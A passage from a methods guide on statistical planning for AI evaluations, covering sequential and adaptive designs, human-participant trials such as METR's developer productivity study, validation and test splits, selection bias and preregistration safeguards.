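These are maximums, and the team will often stop sooner. Its chance of stopping by the third look is better than even with Pocock's version, after about 710 tasks, and roughly one in three with O'Brien–Fleming, after about 600. The betting test needs more tasks than the team has, and with 1,200 its power would be about 76%. The test would need still more tasks if the true lead or discordance rate differed much from the values used to set the bets.

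Sequential designs save the most tasks when the difference is larger than the team assumed. If A's true lead were 15 points, Pocock's version would stop at the first look, after 238 tasks, about 97% of the time. An internal pilot that counts disagreements can't save those tasks, because the count doesn't measure A's lead.

However, a test that stops early tends to overestimate the difference. At the first look in Pocock's version, a result is significant only if the observed lead reaches nearly 9 points. If the true lead is 5 points, every test that stops there in A's favour will therefore give an estimate almost twice the true lead, or larger. A team that needs an accurate estimate should continue to the planned sample size or use an estimate that corrects for early stopping.

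### Guidance from drug regulators

Drug regulators generally prefer blinded reviews of the sample size because hiding the groups removes possible sources of bias, according to Gera and Friede (2020) in *Blinded sample size re-calculation in multiple composite population designs*. Mütze and colleagues report that an older guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common standards for drug regulation, requires sponsors to address whether and how they kept the data blinded. Group-sequential designs are also well established, and Kairalla and colleagues called them by far the most widely used adaptive designs in confirmatory trials.

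Sample-size revisions are less common. Xu and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found 27 clinical trials with a re-estimated sample size, nine of which used blinded methods. A trial of iron treatment for young children combined registration with an internal pilot. In *Optimizing early child development for young children with non-anemic iron deficiency*, Abdullah, Thorpe and colleagues (2015) planned for 75 children per group and stated in the published protocol that they would recalculate this number from an internal pilot. Parents, doctors, analysts and investigators would not know which children received iron until the final analysis.

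A new international guideline, ICH's E20 *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), is still a draft, which went out for consultation after ICH endorsed it in June 2025. It covers confirmatory trials that allow pre-specified changes based on an interim analysis, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*. FDA's US version, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), is a non-binding draft from September 2025, marked as not for implementation.

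*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies and European industry groups have praised the draft overall but object to its expectation that sponsors justify choosing an adaptive design. The companies argue that this takes more effort than justifying a conventional one. For an AI evaluation, the extra work could be small if the team adjusts the sample size using only the number of disagreements, because a short proof shows that the false-positive rate stays controlled. A plan that adjusts the sample size based on the observed lead needs more justification, because its false-positive rate depends on the exact rule and test.

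The FDA's existing guidance on adaptive designs advises sponsors to limit what people can infer from a change. According to a summary on a pharmaceutical trade site, *FDA's Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials*, sponsors could tell trial sites that enrolment has not yet reached its target, without revealing the new target. The team in the example can safely publish its new total of 1,091 tasks, because the number depends only on how often A and B disagree. If the total depended on A's lead, the team would have to keep it from anyone who could influence the remaining runs or their scoring.

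## Sizing evaluations that use human participants

Suppose the team now wants to know whether developers finish more tasks when they work with configuration A than with B. The same formula applies, but much of the variance now comes from the developers, who differ in skill, habits and motivation and may use the same tool in very different ways. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 77 novices access to language models in a laboratory for eight weeks, and individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. People also drop out, and each participant costs money.

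### Many responses from few people

Each person forms a cluster, so the design effect applies. If 20 developers each attempt 50 tasks, the team gets 1,000 outcomes. If each developer uses only one configuration and outcomes from the same developer have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 1,000 outcomes are then equivalent to about 93 independent ones, far fewer than the 966 in the team's plan. Adding tasks would barely help, because outcomes from 20 developers can never be equivalent to more than 100 independent ones, which is the number of developers divided by the correlation.

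| How the team collects 1,000 outcomes | Worth in independent outcomes, correlation 0.05 | Worth in independent outcomes, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people, 100 tasks each | 168 | 48 |
| 50 people, 20 tasks each | 513 | 208 |
| 200 people, 5 tasks each | 833 | 556 |
| 1,000 people, 1 task each | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The team can do better by having every developer use both configurations on different tasks. Each developer's general ability then cancels out, but A may still help some developers more than others. If A's true advantage had a standard deviation of 20 points across developers, the average over 20 developers would have a standard error of about 4.5 points even with unlimited tasks. To detect a 5-point advantage with 80% power, the team would need at least 126 developers.

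Some studies can't use this design. A novice who has learned to grow cells with a language model's help cannot unlearn the skill and repeat the task without the model, so Hong and colleagues had to compare two separate groups.

### A completion rate that was too optimistic

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76) or the internet and language models (77). Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

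Hong and colleagues began their power calculation with success rates for each task from pilot simulations, which were 53%, 58.5% and 42% for the internet group. If success on each task were independent, 13% of people would complete all three. They assumed a correlation of 0.40 between growing cells and producing the virus, which raised the figure to 18.8%. For the group with language models, they assumed that 40.4% would complete all three. Detecting that difference with 90% power in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level would require about 75 people per group.

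In the trial, five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the language-model group (5.2%) completed the sequence. These rates were about a third and an eighth of the assumed rates, respectively. Hong and colleagues conclude that the tasks were much harder for novices than the pilot and expert advice had suggested. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted rates of 12% and 27%, which were somewhat closer. Planning from those figures would have required about 118 people per group.

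Even with so few completions, the trial could rule out a large absolute benefit. It was designed to detect a difference of 21.6 percentage points, and the results are hard to reconcile with a benefit of more than about 7 points. A large relative benefit is still possible, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Language models might have cut the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

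Detecting a relative effect takes more participants when the baseline is low. With the same test and 90% power, detecting a doubling from 18.8% takes about 97 people per group, while detecting a doubling from 6.6% takes about 350. A team therefore has to decide whether its smallest effect of interest is a number of percentage points or a ratio. If it is a ratio, overestimating the baseline can leave the study with far too few participants to detect it.

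Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion at the observed baseline, and 73% power to detect a tripling. These figures look too high for the final analysis. The registration specified a z-test, but the later statistical plan replaced it with the more conservative Fisher's exact test because completions were rare. On the same assumptions, the exact test has roughly 24% power for a doubling and just under 60% for a tripling.

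An internal pilot could have revealed the problem without showing which group was ahead. The plan implied that about 30% of all participants would complete the sequence, but only 6% did. All 153 people entered the trial in a single batch, so it was too late to add participants by the time the low rate was clear. Recruiting in two waves would have made a correction possible, although the study would have taken longer.

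Another option is to measure partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into smaller steps, and the language-model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. A statistical model gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that language models helped people progress further. These results can help in designing the next trial, but the researchers turned to the smaller steps because completion rates were low. A future trial could register progress through the steps as its main outcome and base its sample size on that.

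### Allowing for dropout

Hong and colleagues aimed to recruit 160 people, ten more than the calculation required, and enrolled 153. Of these, 25 (16%) left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis rightly included them. People who stay may differ from people who leave, and if the reasons for leaving differ between groups, excluding those who left undoes the randomisation.

Researchers usually allow for dropout by dividing the required sample by the share of people expected to stay. With 16% dropout, 75 people per group becomes about 90. That is enough if dropout only removes data. But if everyone who leaves counts as a failure, dropout also shrinks the difference between the groups. Success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% would become about 15.7% and 33.8%, and the trial would need 96 people per group.

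One secondary result depended on which participants were included. Among all participants, 68.8% of the language-model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells (p = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The first comparison deserves more weight because it keeps the groups as randomised. Growing cells was also one of four secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests.

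### METR's trial with software developers

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with far fewer people and many tasks per person. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin flip usually decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their completion times by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39% longer).

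With an interval that wide, the trial had 80% power to detect a true slowdown of about 25% or a true time saving of about 20%. If AI had saved as much time as the developers predicted, the trial would have had about a 93% chance of detecting the saving. A trial of this size would detect a true slowdown of 19% only about 60% of the time.

Becker and colleagues improved precision by asking developers, before randomizing each task, how long it would take. These forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so adjusting for them removes roughly a third of the variance. That improves precision about as much as adding 50% more tasks. Collecting forecasts is much cheaper than adding tasks when developers earn $150 an hour and tasks take two hours on average. At that rate, pay for the 246 tasks comes to about $74,000.

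The main interval treats the tasks as separate observations. Becker and colleagues justify this on the grounds that they randomised tasks and did not draw the developers at random. Clustering by developer gave similar results, but resampling first the developers and then their tasks gave a somewhat wider interval. This matters because the main interval's lower limit was only 2%, so it would not have to widen much to include zero. As with benchmarks, the right choice depends on whom the claim is about. The tasks can support a claim about these 16 developers, but the sample size for a claim about experienced developers in general is 16.

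Results for subgroups can depend on a single person. Becker and colleagues found that AI sped up work by roughly 25% among developers with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor, the main AI code editor in the study, but this group contained only one developer. After publication, a second developer reported having more than 100 hours of experience before the study. Including that person's tasks in the group would have reduced the estimated speedup to about zero.

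### When people refuse the control condition

In August 2025, METR began a new experiment with more developers and newer tools, but METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes the data as an unreliable signal. According to the commentary *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), developers had come to rely on AI so heavily that they would not work under the control condition, which prohibited it. In the first trial, one participant had already said they were unlikely to join another study that took AI away for half of their work.

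METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion times by 18% among developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. Among new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Neither result is significant, but selection bias is a bigger problem than low power. The developers and tasks missing from the experiment may be the ones for which AI saves the most time, so METR trusts the estimate for new recruits less than the one from the first trial, even though its interval is narrower. Recruiting more of the remaining developers would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

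METR is therefore changing the design of the study and looking for other ways to measure productivity. A team planning a similar trial should ask in its pilot whether people will accept being assigned to either condition, and record who refuses and which tasks they withhold. If many refuse, the team needs a different comparison, such as one AI tool against another. This comparison would answer a different question, so it would need its own smallest effect of interest.

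### Simulating a study from its pilot

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compares how well people and the language model Llama 3.3 can fool an automatic lie detector. Each attacker had up to ten attempts to rewrite a true statement to look like a lie, or a lie to look true. The researchers calculated the sample size for a test of whether the gap between people and the model depended on the direction of the rewrite.

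The formula for a simple average doesn't fit this design, because statements are grouped by topic and several attackers may receive the same statement. Pfründer and colleagues instead fitted a multilevel model to a pilot of 386 attack sequences, each made up of one attacker's attempts on one statement. The model separates variation between topics, between statements and between attacks on the same statement. The researchers then used it to simulate 1,000 datasets for each candidate sample size. With the pilot's topics and statements, power was 76% for 304 sequences, 93% for 456 and 97% for 608.

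These figures assume that the pilot estimated the effect correctly, so Pfründer and colleagues repeated the simulations with smaller effects. At 75% of the pilot effect, 608 sequences still gave at least 80% power. At half the effect, reaching 80% power took 1,216 sequences. At a quarter of the effect, no sample size they tried was large enough. They set a target of 650 and collected 660. Specifying a smallest effect of interest would have given them a reason to choose among these percentages.

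They expected to exclude about 10% of the sequences but excluded 24%, which left 501. They excluded 16% of the model's sequences for making statements too short. They excluded 11% of the human participants' sequences for failed attention checks and then the 70 rewrites that raters had judged least faithful to the original, for a total loss of 32%. A plan should therefore set a separate exclusion allowance for each group.

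The final analysis also used a significance level of 0.01, although the simulations had used 0.05. If the true effect had been 75% of the pilot effect, the 501 sequences would have given roughly 75% power at the planned level but only a little over 50% at the stricter one. Neither change mattered because the observed effect was so large. People made 52% of true statements look false, compared with 4% for the model.

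However, the power calculation did not cover Pfründer and colleagues' finding of no difference in how many attempts people and the model needed to make truths look deceptive. People needed an estimated 22% more attempts (p = 0.061), and the data are compatible with anything from no difference to about 50% more. The null result is therefore weak evidence that people and the model were equally efficient.

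### Replacing a favourable estimate with a cautious one

In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) chose their sample size for precision instead of power. Participants had five short conversations with a language model told to sound masculine, feminine or somewhere in between, and rated each on a seven-point scale. With three models and seven levels of instruction, there were 21 averages to estimate, and the researchers wanted a 95% interval of no more than ±0.30 points for each.

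The pilot had 53 usable participants and 265 ratings. The correlation between ratings from the same person was 0.011, which would make five ratings from one person almost as informative as one rating each from five people. Fadaei and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.20 when planning the main study, in case it was higher there. A pilot of this size is compatible with a correlation of up to about 0.1, so sampling error alone could justify some increase. The pilot also used only one model and no set conversation topics, whereas the main study had three models and four topic conditions. People might differ more consistently in how they judged those conversations.

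They set the standard deviation at 2.05, the largest value in any pilot condition, rather than 1.45, the maximum from a model fitted to all the pilot data. For each candidate sample size, they then simulated 2,000 random assignments of people to models, levels and topics. With 1,060 participants, all 21 intervals were narrow enough in 95.1% of the simulations.

By a rough calculation, raising the assumed correlation from the pilot's 0.011 to 0.20 probably added only about 10% to the required sample, while the higher standard deviation added about 80%. The correlation had a small effect because the study assigned one of the seven levels at random in each conversation, so a person seldom contributed more than one rating to any average. If all five of a person's ratings had gone into the same average, the higher correlation would have increased the required sample by 72%. With the pilot values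 for both correlation and standard deviation, about 540 participants would have been enough.

The main study's standard deviations were between 1.30 and 1.49 at the seven levels, so the pilot's lower figure would have been about right. The extra participants made the intervals narrower than planned, at roughly ±0.2 points. Narrower intervals help when comparing models, because the difference between two averages with intervals of ±0.30 would have an interval of about ±0.42.

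The 520 or so extra people recruited as a precaution in this study added only about £1,300 in pay, since each participant earned around £2.50 (£6.12 an hour for about 24 minutes). In the biology trial, doubling the sample would have required laboratory space and wages for another 153 people for eight weeks.

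## Separating validation data from test data

The team can run its 100 validation tasks as often as it likes, because their results are not evidence for the final claim. The 1,200 test tasks are for one planned analysis. That analysis becomes less trustworthy if the team has already used results from the test tasks to make decisions about A or B.

### What each split is for

| Decision | Validation tasks | Test tasks |
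|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts, tools and token budgets | As often as the team likes | Never |
| Setting thresholds and exclusion rules | As often as the team likes | Never |
| Fixing the scoring code | Any time before the plan is final | Only for a clear fault, reporting the scores before and after |
| Estimating the variance and the number of tasks | By the registered rule | Only by counting disagreements, as in an internal pilot |
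| Testing whether A and B differ | Informally | Once |

Scoring code often needs more fixes than a team expects. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) tested an agent that answers business questions by querying a database. Lee found six defects in the scoring code during the project, and correcting two of them changed results already reported internally. A team that first discovers such a defect in its test results has to choose a correction while knowing which configuration would benefit.

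### How selection inflates a score

Suppose the team tries ten versions of A's prompt on the 100 validation tasks, and every version would pass 60% of tasks in the long run. Each score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winning version would score about 67.5%, or 7.5 points too high. In practice, the versions would tend to fail on the same tasks, which would reduce the excess. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 5.3 points.

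The winner's expected score on fresh tasks is still 60%. But if the team tested each of the ten independent versions on the validation tasks against a known pass rate of 60%, the chance that at least one would appear significantly better would be about 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single version. More tasks would reduce the inflation in the winner's score but not remove it. Even if the team chose among the ten versions using all 1,200 test tasks, the winner's score would be about 2.2 points too high.

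Leaderboards have the same problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) notes that among models with equal true performance, scores near the top tend to be too high and scores near the bottom too low.

The error can build up over repeated selection. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examined automated loops that propose new candidates, score them and decide which to keep. After 19 rounds, the gain measured on the selection items exceeded the gain on 300 held-out items by an average of 10.8 points with 16 selection items, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256. A statistical correction removed most of the average error. But with 16 items and a greedy rule for accepting candidates, the corrected gain could still be 8.5 points too low in one setting and 5.8 too high in another.

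Selection can inflate a score even when memorised answers contribute nothing to it. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an automatic optimiser produced a prompt that was almost half memorised answers, but these earned no reward, even on the questions they came from. The paper attributes the large gap between validation and held-out scores to selection on a small sample with a noisy grader. The prompt still raised the agent's score from 0.702 to 0.781 on topics not used in the optimisation.

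Lee published both validation and test scores, with 80 tasks in each split. Lee had evaluated the validation split six times and used it once more to set a threshold, but ran the test split only once. The agent succeeded on 73.8% of validation tasks and 53.7% of test tasks. Selection on the validation split probably explains only part of this drop, because the score of a larger model that Lee had only prompted also fell, from 47.5% to 30.0%. The agent's lead over that model hardly changed, from 26 points to 24, although its lead over a smaller model given worked examples shrank from 43 points to 26. Without the other models' scores, readers could not have told how much of the agent's drop came from harder test tasks.

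The agent also had an optional step that withheld doubtful answers or passed them to a larger model. This step gained one task out of 80 on the validation data, which Lee had used to tune it, and lost two on the test data.

### Why validation data can set the sample size

The team can use the same validation tasks to choose A's prompt and to estimate the variance. After the validation run, the registered rule gives a fixed number of test tasks, n. If the test tasks are independent of the validation tasks and A and B are equally good, a test with that n has a 5% false-positive rate. Averaging over every n that the validation run could have produced gives

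overall false-positive rate = Σ P(n) × 0.05 = 0.05

where P(n) is the probability that the rule gives n.

This holds even if the variance estimate is badly wrong. If the estimate is too low, the test is more likely to miss a real difference, but its false positive rate doesn't increase.

### Dividing the tasks

Validation and test tasks are not independent if near-copies of the same task appear in both splits. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A leads by 7 points on the validation tasks by chance, and each of those tasks has near-copies in the test split. With the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, A's expected lead on the near-copies is 0.2 × 7, or 1.4 points. The team should therefore keep each family of near-copies in a single split. If its 1,300 tasks form 325 families of four, it can put 25 families in the validation split and 300 in the test split.

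What counts as a family depends on the benchmark. *CEPO* (2026), a study of prompt optimisation, kept all questions about the same document together. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether models notice omissions in clinical notes and divided its data by consultation because items from the same consultation share a transcript and a list of facts.

The team should then assign families at random within each type of task, so that both splits have a similar mix. A similar mix is hard to get with few families. Lee divided 400 tasks into 240 for development, 80 for validation and 80 for testing, and kept each template family in one split. All 16 ambiguous questions in the test came from two families about e-commerce, while the development split had six such families covering two kinds of business. As a result, the test never exercised the agent's main method of detecting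 ambiguity. Lee noticed the imbalance only after fixing the split and rightly left it unchanged.

The result is also less certain because the 80 test tasks came from only ten families. Lee's registered analysis, which treated tasks as independent, gave the agent a lead of 23.7 points over the larger model, with an interval from 11.2 to 37.5. Resampling whole families widened the interval to between −12.5 and 56.2 points. This implies a design effect of almost 7, which would make the 80 tasks equivalent to only about 12 independent ones. Both figures are rough, because Lee warns that ten families are too few for a reliable interval.

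The random assignment should follow a fixed rule so that nobody can try several splits and keep the most convenient one. A hash function can do this because it always turns the same identifier into the same random-looking number. Sun, Harn and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Intervention KV Retention via Set-Conditioned Diversity*, used one to split the 500 problems of MATH-500. They divided each problem's hash by five, then put problems with a remainder of 0 or 1 in the development split and the rest in the confirmation split.

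This gave the team 201 and 299 problems instead of exactly 200 and 300. To get exact numbers, the team can sort the families of each type by hash and take the first thirteenth for validation. It has to choose the rule before anyone runs a configuration, because otherwise it could try different hash functions.

### Checking that the splits resemble each other

The validation estimate of d is useful only if A and B disagree about as often on the test tasks as on the validation tasks. The team cannot check this directly before the test, but it can compare the two splits on known features of the tasks, such as type, source, author, length and the time an expert needs to complete them. If there are many features, it can train a simple classifier to predict which split a task belongs to. If the classifier does no better than chance on tasks held back from its training, these features give no sign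 that the splits differ.

*CEPO* used a different check and found that scores on its own test split closely matched scores on the original split. This comparison is useful in a report, but a team cannot use it for planning because it requires test results.

A random validation split will differ slightly from the full set of tasks by chance. If half of all tasks involve coding, the share in a random validation split of 100 will typically be about 5 points above or below 50%. A difference of 20 points suggests a mistake in the split or a change in how the tasks were written.

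The team can correct for a known difference between the validation and test tasks by weighting its estimate. Suppose that half of the validation tasks but 70% of the test tasks involve coding, and that A and B disagree on 21 of the 50 coding tasks and 10 of the 50 others in the validation set. The weighted discordance rate is 0.7 × 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.354, which raises the required sample size from 966 to 1,104. The registered rule has to specify the weighting and the task types, or the team could pick whichever categories give a convenient sample size.

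Unlike these checks, an internal pilot can show whether tuning has changed how often A and B disagree on the validation tasks, because it measures how often they disagree on the test tasks.

### Keeping pilot tasks out of the final analysis

Adding the 100 validation tasks to the 966 test tasks after the test can bias the comparison, because the team may have chosen A's final prompt for doing well on those 100 tasks. Suppose A led by 7 points on them by chance and is really no better than B. Pooling would raise the chance of wrongly declaring A better from 2.5% to about 4.9%, while narrowing the confidence interval by only about 5%.

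Deciding on pooling after seeing the test result would be even worse, because the team would get a second chance at significance. Sun and colleagues ran their final test on the 299 confirmation problems alone, although they also had results for the development problems.

The team can keep the internal pilot's tasks in the test set because it fixed both configurations before running the pilot and saw only the number of disagreements. After the final analysis, it can also add the test tasks to the validation split for its next project.

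### How large the validation split should be

A larger pilot gives a better estimate of d, but the improvement soon becomes small. If A and B still disagreed on 31% of tasks, enlarging the pilot from 100 to 300 tasks would lower the 80% upper limit on d from about 0.35 to 0.33. The cautious sample size would fall from 1,091 to about 1,040. The team would therefore use 200 more validation tasks to save about 50 test tasks. With 1,300 tasks in total, it would have only 1,000 left for the test, fewer than the roughly 1,040 it would need.

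Choosing between prompts is a better reason for a larger validation split. Suppose one prompt is truly 5 points better than another and their results differ on 31% of tasks. The better prompt would score higher about 82% of the time with 100 tasks and 94% with 300.

Smaller sets are much less reliable. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development items right but differed by about 8 points on 120 held-out items. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found a gain of 5.2 points on 20 consultations, based on eight wins and three losses (p = 0.23), that did not appear on 47 held-out consultations. The researchers had decided to adopt a new prompt only if it beat the old one on held-out data, so they kept the old one. An early version of Sun and colleagues' method gained 5.6 points on 50 problems but at most 0.5 points in runs of 200.

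### When items are scarce

Splitting leaves fewer items for the test, but the team loses little precision as a result. With d at 0.31, adding the 100 validation tasks to the 1,200 test tasks would lower the minimum detectable effect only from 4.5 points to 4.3.

The objection is stronger for small benchmarks. *VeRO* (2026), a study of agents that improve other agents, had 137 suitable tasks from the training split of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. It rejected a split into sets of 40, 47 and 50 because individual tasks would have had too much influence on the scores. Instead, it used 50 tasks for optimisation and a separate public set of 87 for the final evaluation. This left no separate split for selection but still kept the optimiser away from the final tasks.

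Cross-validation makes fuller use of scarce items. The evaluator divides the data many times, trains a system on one part each time, tests it on the other and averages the scores. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured how much larger a single test set would have to be to give the same precision. On real data, 20 splits were worth up to about 11 times as many test items. The gain G from K splits is approximately

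G = K / (1 + (K − 1) × ω)

where ω is the correlation between the errors of two trained versions on the same items, multiplied by the share of items held out in each split.

These gains apply to training methods, which produce a different system on each split. Configurations A and B are fixed, so apart from inconsistency between runs, they would make the same errors every time and the correlation would be 1. With a fifth of the tasks held out each time, ω would be 0.2 and the gain could never exceed 5, so running every task once would be just as good.

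The team could use cross-validation to compare two automatic prompt optimisers, because it could run each one from scratch on every split. It could not do this with hand-written prompts, because the developers would remember tasks from earlier splits. Eve and colleagues also found that a significance test within one cross-validation run often misses real differences. In one comparison of two language models, using 20 splits identified the model with the higher average score in 56% of runs, compared with 24% for a single split. *BT-APE* (2026), a paper on a prompt optimiser, acknowledged that cross-validation would have given tighter intervals, but it used one split and ran the test part once, on the final prompt.

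*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests another kind of repeated splitting. After tuning ends, the evaluator fixes a shortlist of configurations and repeatedly splits a separate pool of items in two. In each split, the evaluator uses one part to set each configuration's weight and the other to measure the configurations' performance. The method estimates how well the whole selection rule performs on new items.

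In their main experiments, however, Zhang and colleagues used a setting that weights the configurations nearly equally. If ten configurations scored between 55% and 65%, the best would get a weight of about 10.5% and the worst about 9.5%. The estimate would be close to the shortlist's average score, which is of little use to a team that plans to deploy the winner. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can differ from the performance of the configuration that tuning selects.

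A third approach is to limit what developers can learn from the test items. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a reusable holdout, which developers can query only through a program. The program checks whether a system's average score on the holdout is close to its score on the development data. If so, it reports only that. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added.

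If the items are independent, the number of queries this method can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout. But the number of times it can catch overfitting grows only with the square of that size, as *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out. The team can't work out from these growth rates alone how many queries 1,200 tasks would support, and the rates don't apply if the team treats related tasks as independent. The noise also reduces power. If the team took its final result from such a program and the noise had a standard deviation of 1 point, power with 966 tasks would fall from 80% to about 69%.

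Dwork and colleagues also bound how much looking at the test data early can raise the chance of a false result. If developers have received k yes-or-no answers about the holdout, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sets of answers, so the chance is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be with fresh data. Suppose the team had used three such answers to choose A's prompt. To guarantee a 5% false-positive rate by this bound, it would have to test at 0.05/8, or about 0.006, and would need 1,573 tasks instead of 966. The reusable holdout is therefore more useful for checking progress during development than for replacing the final test.

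### Test data that researchers had already seen

Test items can influence development even when they are in a separate split. Before running the test, Lee found five phrases in the agent's synonym dictionary that matched all 16 ambiguous test questions but no development or validation questions. These phrases could only have come from the test split. Lee removed them, but could not undo any design decisions made by someone who had seen those questions. Lee therefore describes the test as "a single frozen evaluation with disclosed prior exposure".

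The confirmation problems in Sun and colleagues' study were not completely new either. Their method selects which parts of a model's working memory to keep when space is short. They chose one of its settings using only the development problems, but they took the baseline scores from an earlier run and had already tried another setting on the confirmation problems. Those results may have encouraged them to continue with the method. There is no sign that selection inflated the final result, since the average gain was about 2.1 points on the confirmation problems, compared with 0.75 on the development problems.

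*Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), which tested fine-tuned agents on new kinds of scenario, warns against treating its held-out splits as a preregistered, one-time test, because the developers designed the training material and the benchmark alongside earlier evaluations.

Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) are similarly open in *Bias at the Borderline*, a study of peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They asked whether borderline papers with no author from a top-25 institution were accepted less often than others with the same review scores. They used a hash to divide the submissions into a discovery half and a "confirmatory" half, but say that the second half was not truly held out. The same authors could appear in both halves, and the researchers had developed their data-processing code with access to all the submissions, so an error in that code could have produced the same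 false pattern in both halves.

The acceptance gap was 0.5 points in the discovery half and 1.6 in the confirmatory half, and neither passed a strict test that shuffled the institution labels. Ibrahim and colleagues then ran the same analysis on 5,486 borderline submissions from 2026, which they had not collected or examined before registering their expanded plan. This gap was 2.8 points and passed the shuffling test (p = 0.033). An evaluation team that has already seen its test tasks can likewise write new ones and run the registered analysis on those.

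## Showing that the test data were not used early

Lee and Ibrahim and colleagues told readers that someone had already seen their test data. Readers would probably never have found out otherwise.

Suppose the team privately runs A and B on all 1,200 test tasks before registering a plan. It then looks for a number of tasks at which the difference is significant, registers a plan with that sample size, waits a day and reports the saved results. Any sample size from 621 to 1,200 would look reasonable, because the formula gives those totals for discordance rates between 0.20 and 0.38, and the team can claim to have assumed whichever rate it needs. If A and B are equally good, the chance of a significant result somewhere in that range is about 15% instead of 5%.

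Psychologists call this PARKing, or preregistering after results are known. The definition in *PARKing*, a glossary entry from the open-research training group FORRT, covers repeating an experiment many times before registering it. The entry cites Yamada's *How to Crack Pre-registration* (2018). Ikeda, Xu and colleagues (2019) later showed that a researcher can use eight questionable practices to get a significant result even from a preregistered study.

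*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) says it is usually fine to register a study when the test items are already public, as long as the system's outputs and scores do not yet exist. But as Thomas, Gligorić and Shah point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), a released model is always accessible, so a registration date doesn't show whether the outputs already existed.

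Several safeguards make early use harder or easier to detect, but each leaves a gap.

| Safeguard | What it shows | What could still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Outside time stamp on the plan | The plan existed by that time | The team ran the test before then |
| Hashes of plan, data and code | The published files match the hashed ones | The team hashed several plans, or ran other code |
| Labels in outside custody | The team could not score its outputs alone | The custodian leaked labels or scored trial runs |
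| Items created after registration | Nobody ran those items earlier | The team created several sets and kept one |
| Script that runs once | Nobody overwrote the first result by accident | Someone ran a copy elsewhere |
| Access log | Who opened the data on that system, and when | Someone used a copy outside the system |
| List of deviations | Which departures the team admits | The team missed or hid others |

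### Time stamps and hashes

Hash functions can identify whole files as well as assign tasks to splits. Changing anything in a file changes its hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. The team can therefore publish the hash of its plan before the test and release the plan afterward, so that anyone can check that the plan matches the hash.

Proof of a file's date has to come from someone other than the researchers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used OpenTimestamps, a service that records file hashes in the public Bitcoin ledger. An entry proves only that the file existed by the time of the ledger's next block. That block came before the first results for four steps of the study, but 5 to 22 minutes after them for the other three. For those three, readers have only the researchers' own logs to show that the file came before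 the results. The researchers could have removed this doubt by waiting for the block before starting each step.

A series of time stamps gives readers more to check. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) registered hashes with OSF, a public research registry, at four stages from the plan to the final results. The registrations are now public, so readers can confirm that the released plan is identical to the original. The evidence for when the follow-up work was done, however, is in private records.

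Private records are harder to assess. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that the researchers committed 83 of 88 registered predictions to their code repository before the recorded time of the corresponding run. They committed two afterwards, and the other three have no recorded run time. A commit normally takes its date from the researcher's computer, whose clock the researcher can change. The hosting server keeps a more reliable record of when it received each file, but this repository is private and the researchers offer that record only on request.

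Even a perfectly dated hash can't show that nobody had run the test before, or that the file is truthful, since an invented access log can be hashed just like a real one. It also doesn't show how many other plans exist. A team could hash ten plans for ten independent comparisons and publish only the one that worked, which would give it a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Registries offer some protection against this. According to Thomas and colleagues, AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate registrations and OSF makes registrations public after an embargo.

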